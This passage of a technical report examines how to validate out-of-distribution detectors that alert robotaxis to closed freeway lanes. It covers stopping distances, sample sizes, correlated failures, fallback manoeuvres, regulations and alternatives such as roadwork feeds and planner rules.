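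These numbers are only illustrative, but each has to come from a calculation like the ones below.

The claim also needs a definition of a closed lane. In 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, between cones in the Bay Area, and onto a shoulder around a police roadblock. A test with only cones would leave out two of these. The definition should also cover closures that crews set up without notice, and closures beside the car as well as ahead of it.

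The claim is based on how often the car enters a hazard rather than how often it fails to detect one, because detection by itself doesn't keep the car out. Waymo's flooded-road recall concerned a car that had detected the water and drove into it anyway.

Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If a fleet passes 2,000 closed lanes a month, an entry rate of 1% means 20 entries a month, and 0.1% means two. Two a month may still be too many if people are working in those lanes.

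### How far ahead the alarm has to come

At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres per second. If it takes one second to raise an alarm and start braking, and then brakes at a firm but not extreme 4 m/s², its stopping distance is

29.1 × 1 + 29.1²/(2 × 4) ≈ 135 metres.

Waiting for five suspicious frames in a row, at ten frames a second, delays braking by half a second and adds about 15 metres to the stopping distance. Braking harder, at 8 m/s², would cut that distance to 82 metres on a dry road, but would give the driver behind much less time to react.

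A cone is hard to detect at 135 metres. The lidar from the earlier example takes a reading every 0.2 degrees, which leaves gaps of 47 centimetres at that distance, so a scan line can miss a cone 30 centimetres wide. Slowing down before deciding whether to stop helps. The car needs 84 metres to drop from 65 to 45 mph and another 71 metres to stop, including a one-second delay each time. The first alarm then has to come 155 metres before the cones instead of 135, but the car can wait until it is 71 metres away to decide whether to stop. At that distance, each cone returns nearly five times as many lidar points as it did at 155 metres.

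Changing lanes can take even more room. At 65 mph, a car travels 174 metres during a one-second delay and a five-second lane change, plus whatever distance it covers while waiting for a gap. Crews on American freeways normally put warning signs well before the cones, which gives a car that can read them much more time, but the Phoenix cars drove past such signs.

When the closed lane is next to the car's own, distance matters much less. The seven cars in the Bay Area were in an open lane and steered out of it between the cones. They only had to stay in their lane, so an alarm one second before the planner chose the closed lane could have been early enough.

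Testers should record how far the car is from the hazard when the alarm first sounds, and compare that with the distance the car needed at its actual speed. If a car is doing 65 mph and the alarm first sounds 60 metres before cones closing its lane, that counts as a miss.

### Sample size

Suppose a car passes n closed lanes and enters none. If its true entry rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the entry rate, which is just under 1% for 300 encounters and just under 0.1% for 3,000. If the car enters one closed lane during the test, a bound of 1% requires about 470 encounters and a bound of 0.1% about 4,700.

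A car has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. A car with a true entry rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 encounters without an entry. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

These figures assume independent encounters, but a thousand frames from one site are far from independent. Suppose the system fails completely on 5% of layouts, and the engineers test it on 300 frames from each of ten sites. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten sites has such a layout. The engineers would then have 3,000 frames without a miss and might report a miss rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 5%. Ten sites without a miss are only enough evidence to conclude that the rate is below about 26%.

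Repeated passes through one site have a similar problem. The seven Bay Area cars on May 18 may have met only one or two layouts between them. The safest method is to count sites rather than passes, and to count a site as failed if any car enters its closed lane. Passes at night or in rain still show whether a layout becomes harder in those conditions.

Collecting thousands of sites is feasible. Ghosh and colleagues labelled more than 5,000 work zones for the ROADWork dataset, although a freeway operator would need freeway closures. The sites also have to resemble those the cars will encounter. If the operator already routes its cars around every planned closure, most of the closures they still encounter will be unplanned, and a test on planned closures will make the system look better than it is.

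### Holding out whole kinds of closure

Three thousand clean encounters support a claim about closures like those in the test. They are weak evidence about kinds of closure the test left out, such as the self-propelled barriers from the earlier example. Unforeseen scenes like these are the main reason to have an OOD detector.

Engineers can simulate unforeseen scenes by removing a whole category, such as road closures marked only by a parked lorry, from the training data and then testing on it. A random split doesn't do this, because it puts lorry closures in both the training and the test set. The engineers have to remove the category from the data used to train the driving model and the detector, and from the data used to set the detector's threshold. If the detector contains a large pretrained model, they also can't be sure that model wasn't trained on similar pictures. It would be better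 for an outside team to choose the categories and keep them secret until the engineers have finalized the design.

The results can differ greatly from those of an ordinary test. The detector UNO, for example, did well on Indian roads only when it had trained on them.

Even a perfect result on held-out categories would be only modest evidence that a detector works on new kinds of closure. Suppose engineers divide closures into 12 categories, hold out each in turn, and find that the detector works on all 12. They have tested only 12 kinds of closure, however many sites each category contains. By the same formula as before, the detector could still fail on up to 22% of kinds. This calculation also assumes that the engineers' categories are a random sample of all the kinds that will ever appear, which is doubtful.

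### When the detector and the driving model fail together

An alarm is useful only where the car would otherwise have made a mistake. If the detector flags every road closure that the driving model handles well and misses the rest, it will prevent no mistakes, even if its detection rate is excellent.

To measure this, engineers can run the detector and the driving model on the same encounters with the alarm disconnected, while a human drives. They record whether the alarm would have come in time and, by simulating the model's plan, whether the car would have entered the closed lane. Suppose 2,000 encounters at different sites give these results:

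| | Car would have stayed out | Car would have entered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 1,918 | 22 | 1,940 |
| No alarm in time | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

The detector caught 97% of closures but missed 18 of the 40 dangerous encounters, or 45%. If its misses were unrelated to the model's mistakes, it would have missed about 3% of those encounters, or roughly one. If the alarm triggered a fallback that always worked, the entry rate would fall from 2% to 0.9%, still nine times the target of one in 1,000.

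The 45% figure rests on 40 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of the model's failures, engineers need at least 29 failures, all of them caught. Collecting 29 failures takes about 1,450 encounters if the model fails in 2% of them and about 29,000 if it fails in 0.1%, so the detector's benefit becomes harder to show as the model improves. Engineers could collect failures faster with an older or deliberately weakened model, but it may fail in different scenes from the model on the road.

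A detector and a model are likely to fail together when they have a lot in common. Yatbaz and colleagues distinguish in their review between monitors that use raw sensor data, the perception network's internal features, or its outputs. A monitor that reads the internal features can't detect anything that those features leave out. One that reads raw lidar points is more likely to fail independently of the model, although fog can affect both.

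Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, describe redundancy across several sensors as one way to stop errors from passing between the modules of a driving system. As a small example, grouping lidar points in the CODA tests found many objects that a camera detector missed. But two sensors provide redundancy only if the OOD detector can raise an alarm based on either one alone. If it combines their data first and the camera data outweighs the lidar data, a camera error can still suppress the alarm.

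Much of this evidence is usually missing, as a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars illustrates. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection*, Chen and Wang (2025) built a monitor from the hidden layers of an object detector and tested it on street scenes from the CARLA simulator. The object detector tended to do worse on images whose features lay farther from those of the training data, and the monitor picked out unrelated images, such as pictures of animals. The first result is encouraging because it relates the monitor's score to the object detector's mistakes and not only to unfamiliarity. But it is an overall trend, so the monitor could still miss many of the worst mistakes. Chen and Wang left tests on real roads to future work.

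### New software

A software update can change which scenes the driving model gets wrong, so the table of shared failures applies only to the version tested. If the detector uses the model's features as input, retraining the model also changes the detector's scores, and the old threshold may no longer fit.

Engineers can quickly replay recorded encounters through the new version, which will reveal many new faults. But developers learn from the failures in these recordings, so after several rounds the software may handle the same recordings better than new closures. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version passes by luck. If a car actually enters 1% of the closures it encounters, it has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 new encounters without entering any. If the developers test 20 such versions, each on a new set of 300, there is a 63% chance that at least one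 passes.

Requiring 3,000 new sites for every update would delay improvements, including safety fixes. A more practical rule would require the operator to replay all the old recordings, test on fewer new sites, and let only part of the fleet use freeways until those cars have passed enough closures with the new version. The operator would also have to report every version it tested, including those that failed.

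### Slowing, stopping, leaving or asking for help

A robotaxi has no driver to take over after an alarm, so it has to respond on its own at first, and any response on a freeway creates some danger.

Slowing is the mildest response. If the car drops to 45 mph while the traffic behind it does 65, a following driver who looks away for three seconds gets 27 metres closer to it. Slowing makes any crash with a worker or machine less severe, but it doesn't keep the car out of the closed lane, since the car can still drive between two cones at 45 mph.

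Stopping more reliably keeps the car out of the coned-off area, but a stationary car in a live lane is a serious hazard. A distracted driver approaching it gets 87 metres closer in three seconds. Stopping on a shoulder is safer if there is one, although work crews and emergency vehicles may be using it. If the alarm comes after the car has crossed the cones, the car may stop in the path of a reversing lorry.

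China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, deals with part of this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, it covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If the person doesn't respond, the car must be able to change lanes during its emergency manoeuvre, so it doesn't have to stop where it is.

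Leaving the freeway avoids the closure completely, but the car may have to cross several lanes, and the next exit could be two miles away, nearly three minutes at 45 mph. The exit ramp may be closed too. Leaving works best when the car gets notice of the closure several miles ahead.

A remote worker can recognise a layout that the software can't, but needs time to look at it. A car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in ten seconds, so remote help is useful only once the car has slowed or stopped. If one confusing closure stops seven cars within a few minutes, their requests for help arrive together, and a poor mobile connection could leave any of them unanswered. Waymo's June remedy provided extra remote help for cars that had already entered a construction zone.

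The fallback determines how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose that in 100,000 hours of freeway driving, a car without a detector meets 2,000 closed lanes, enters 20 of them, and crashes in one of those 20. A detector that stops 90% of the entries would prevent 0.9 crashes on average.

But the detector will also flag closures that the car would have handled correctly. If it flags 90% of those, the car will respond unnecessarily about 1,780 times. If the car stops each time, and one stop in 1,000 causes a crash, these responses cause about 1.8 crashes, twice as many as the detector prevents, even without any false alarms on open roads. If the car only slows, and one slowdown in 20,000 causes a crash, they cause about 0.09 crashes. The operator could then allow about 16,000 false alarms on open roads, or one every six hours, before the detector caused more crashes than it prevented.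 A limit of one every 20 hours leaves a clear benefit.

These inputs are invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that slowing prevents as many entries as stopping does. It also treats a rear-end bump and a crash into a road crew as equally bad. But it shows why testing the detector alone can't establish that the car is safer. An operator needs to measure how often each fallback causes a crash or a near miss, and near misses will be far more common.

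### What the rules and standards ask for

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on "safety of the intended functionality", is the closest fit to this hazard. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles*, say it covers risks from shortcomings in what a system was designed to do, rather than from conventional safety problems such as a broken sensor. An example is a car that enters a closed lane with every part in working order. The standard has developers search for dangerous scenarios, including unknown ones, and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Chen and Wang consider it inadequate for AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic and hard to predict.

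ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, on topics such as training data and monitoring in use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. Both let the developer choose the numbers and require the developer to justify them.

The UN's new rules for automated driving take the same approach. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on June 24, 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts, each for countries under a different treaty. The regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

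Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) analyses the January draft of the other text. Under this draft, a manufacturer must describe the ODD, present a safety case, submit to audits, and monitor its vehicles after launch. The system must detect and respond to whatever matters for driving, and its behaviour must not cause a collision. The draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. In March, Japan's representative said both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

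An amendment proposed in June would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and any use of diverse systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor could use that description to ask about shared failures, but the entry includes no limit on them.

The United States has no federal regulation of automated driving performance. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, so a rule built on safety cases would fit them badly, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country won't adopt the UN text. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January, in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), partly to inform possible federal action. It is also renewing its requirement that companies report incidents involving automated driving, according to an NHTSA notice about that programme.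 Incident reports and recalls can show that cars keep entering closed lanes, but only after the cars have entered them.

California sets minimum test mileages for autonomous vehicles but no numerical standard for detection. The DMV finalised revised rules on April 28, 2026, that strengthen the requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company must complete at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a car met one closed lane every 500 miles, it would meet 100 in 50,000 miles. Entering none of them would support an entry rate below about 3%. Reaching 3,000 encounters would take 1.5 million miles, all on freeways.

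None of these rules and standards appears to set a miss rate, a detection distance or a false alarm limit for unfamiliar scenes. Regulators have good reason to be cautious about setting them, because developers would soon train on any published test set of unfamiliar scenes, and a single number for every kind of surprise would mean very little. But if companies choose their own pass marks, outsiders can't easily tell a demanding safety case from a weak one. Regulators could instead require a company to state its target for a named hazard, such as closed freeway lanes, and to report how many times its cars encountered the hazard and how many times they entered it. Waymo's public filings list only the entries.

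### Ways to manage without an OOD score

The surest way to keep a car out of closed freeway lanes is to keep it off freeways. Either the operator or a regulator can narrow the ODD to do this. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the revised California rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The freeway restriction described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) shows how quickly such a limit can remove a hazard. But passengers then travel on ordinary streets, where trips take longer and the cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists, so total risk could rise. An ODD that allows freeways but excludes roadworks avoids this problem, but the car must then be able to locate the roadworks.

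Published roadwork data can alert the car to planned closures, however strange they look. Some American road agencies already publish work zones in a shared digital format. If the car would enter 1% of closures without a feed, a feed that lists 90% of them would cut the overall rate to 0.1%, provided that the car avoids every listed closure and the unlisted ones are no harder than the rest. They may well be harder, since a closure after a crash is less tidy than one that a crew planned for weeks. A feed can also be out of date or give the wrong lane.

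California has begun to do something similar for emergencies. *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*, in Used Car News, reports that local officials can issue electronic "do not enter" zones, which self-driving cars must leave at once and may not enter. The car doesn't have to recognize the emergency itself, but someone has to draw the zone before the car arrives.

More training on rare scenes addresses the problem directly, since no alarm is needed when the model handles a closure correctly. Fine-tuning by Theodoridis and colleagues showed that this can work for emergency braking. Simulation can also supply thousands of closures for testing without endangering road crews, but it is hard to know whether the simulated workers, cones and lidar readings are realistic enough. The June amendment to the UN text would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits.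 Neither more training nor simulation will produce a closure that nobody thought to simulate.

Engineers can also turn the earlier check for lines of cones into a rule that forbids the planner from crossing such a line unless a person directs it to. This could prevent the planning error that Waymo gave as a possible cause of the Bay Area entries. Engineers can test the rule directly, and it gives the same answer after every update if its inputs are the same. It works only if the car detects the cones and joins them into a line. It could also cause a crash when crossing the cones is the only way to avoid one, so it needs exceptions, and each exception could let the planner enter the closed lane.

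### Whether to rely on a detector

The best argument for an OOD detector is that every alternative requires somebody to foresee the hazard and then exclude it from the ODD, publish it, simulate it or write a rule about it. A general detector might respond to moving barriers the first time a car encounters them, and the car could slow down while it gathers more information. Slowing down has a small enough downside that even a detector that catches half of such scenes could be worth having.

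However, the detector is hardest to validate on the scenes where it would be most valuable. Twelve held-out categories can't support a strong claim about the next unforeseen one, and the detector may fail on the same scenes as the driving model. The hazard may also look familiar, like a row of ordinary cones in a new position. An operator that trusts the alarm might open freeways earlier than it otherwise would, which would put road crews at risk in scenes that the alarm misses.

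The case for relying on a general OOD detector to handle closed freeway lanes is weak. Lane closures are a known and common hazard, so engineers can collect thousands of examples, train a dedicated recogniser, use roadwork data and restrict the planner with a rule. They could then test the whole car against the claim of one entry in 1,000. Adding an OOD detector would be sensible if it only slowed the car. But the operator shouldn't count on the detector to lower the entry rate without first measuring how often it catches closures that the car's other systems get wrong.
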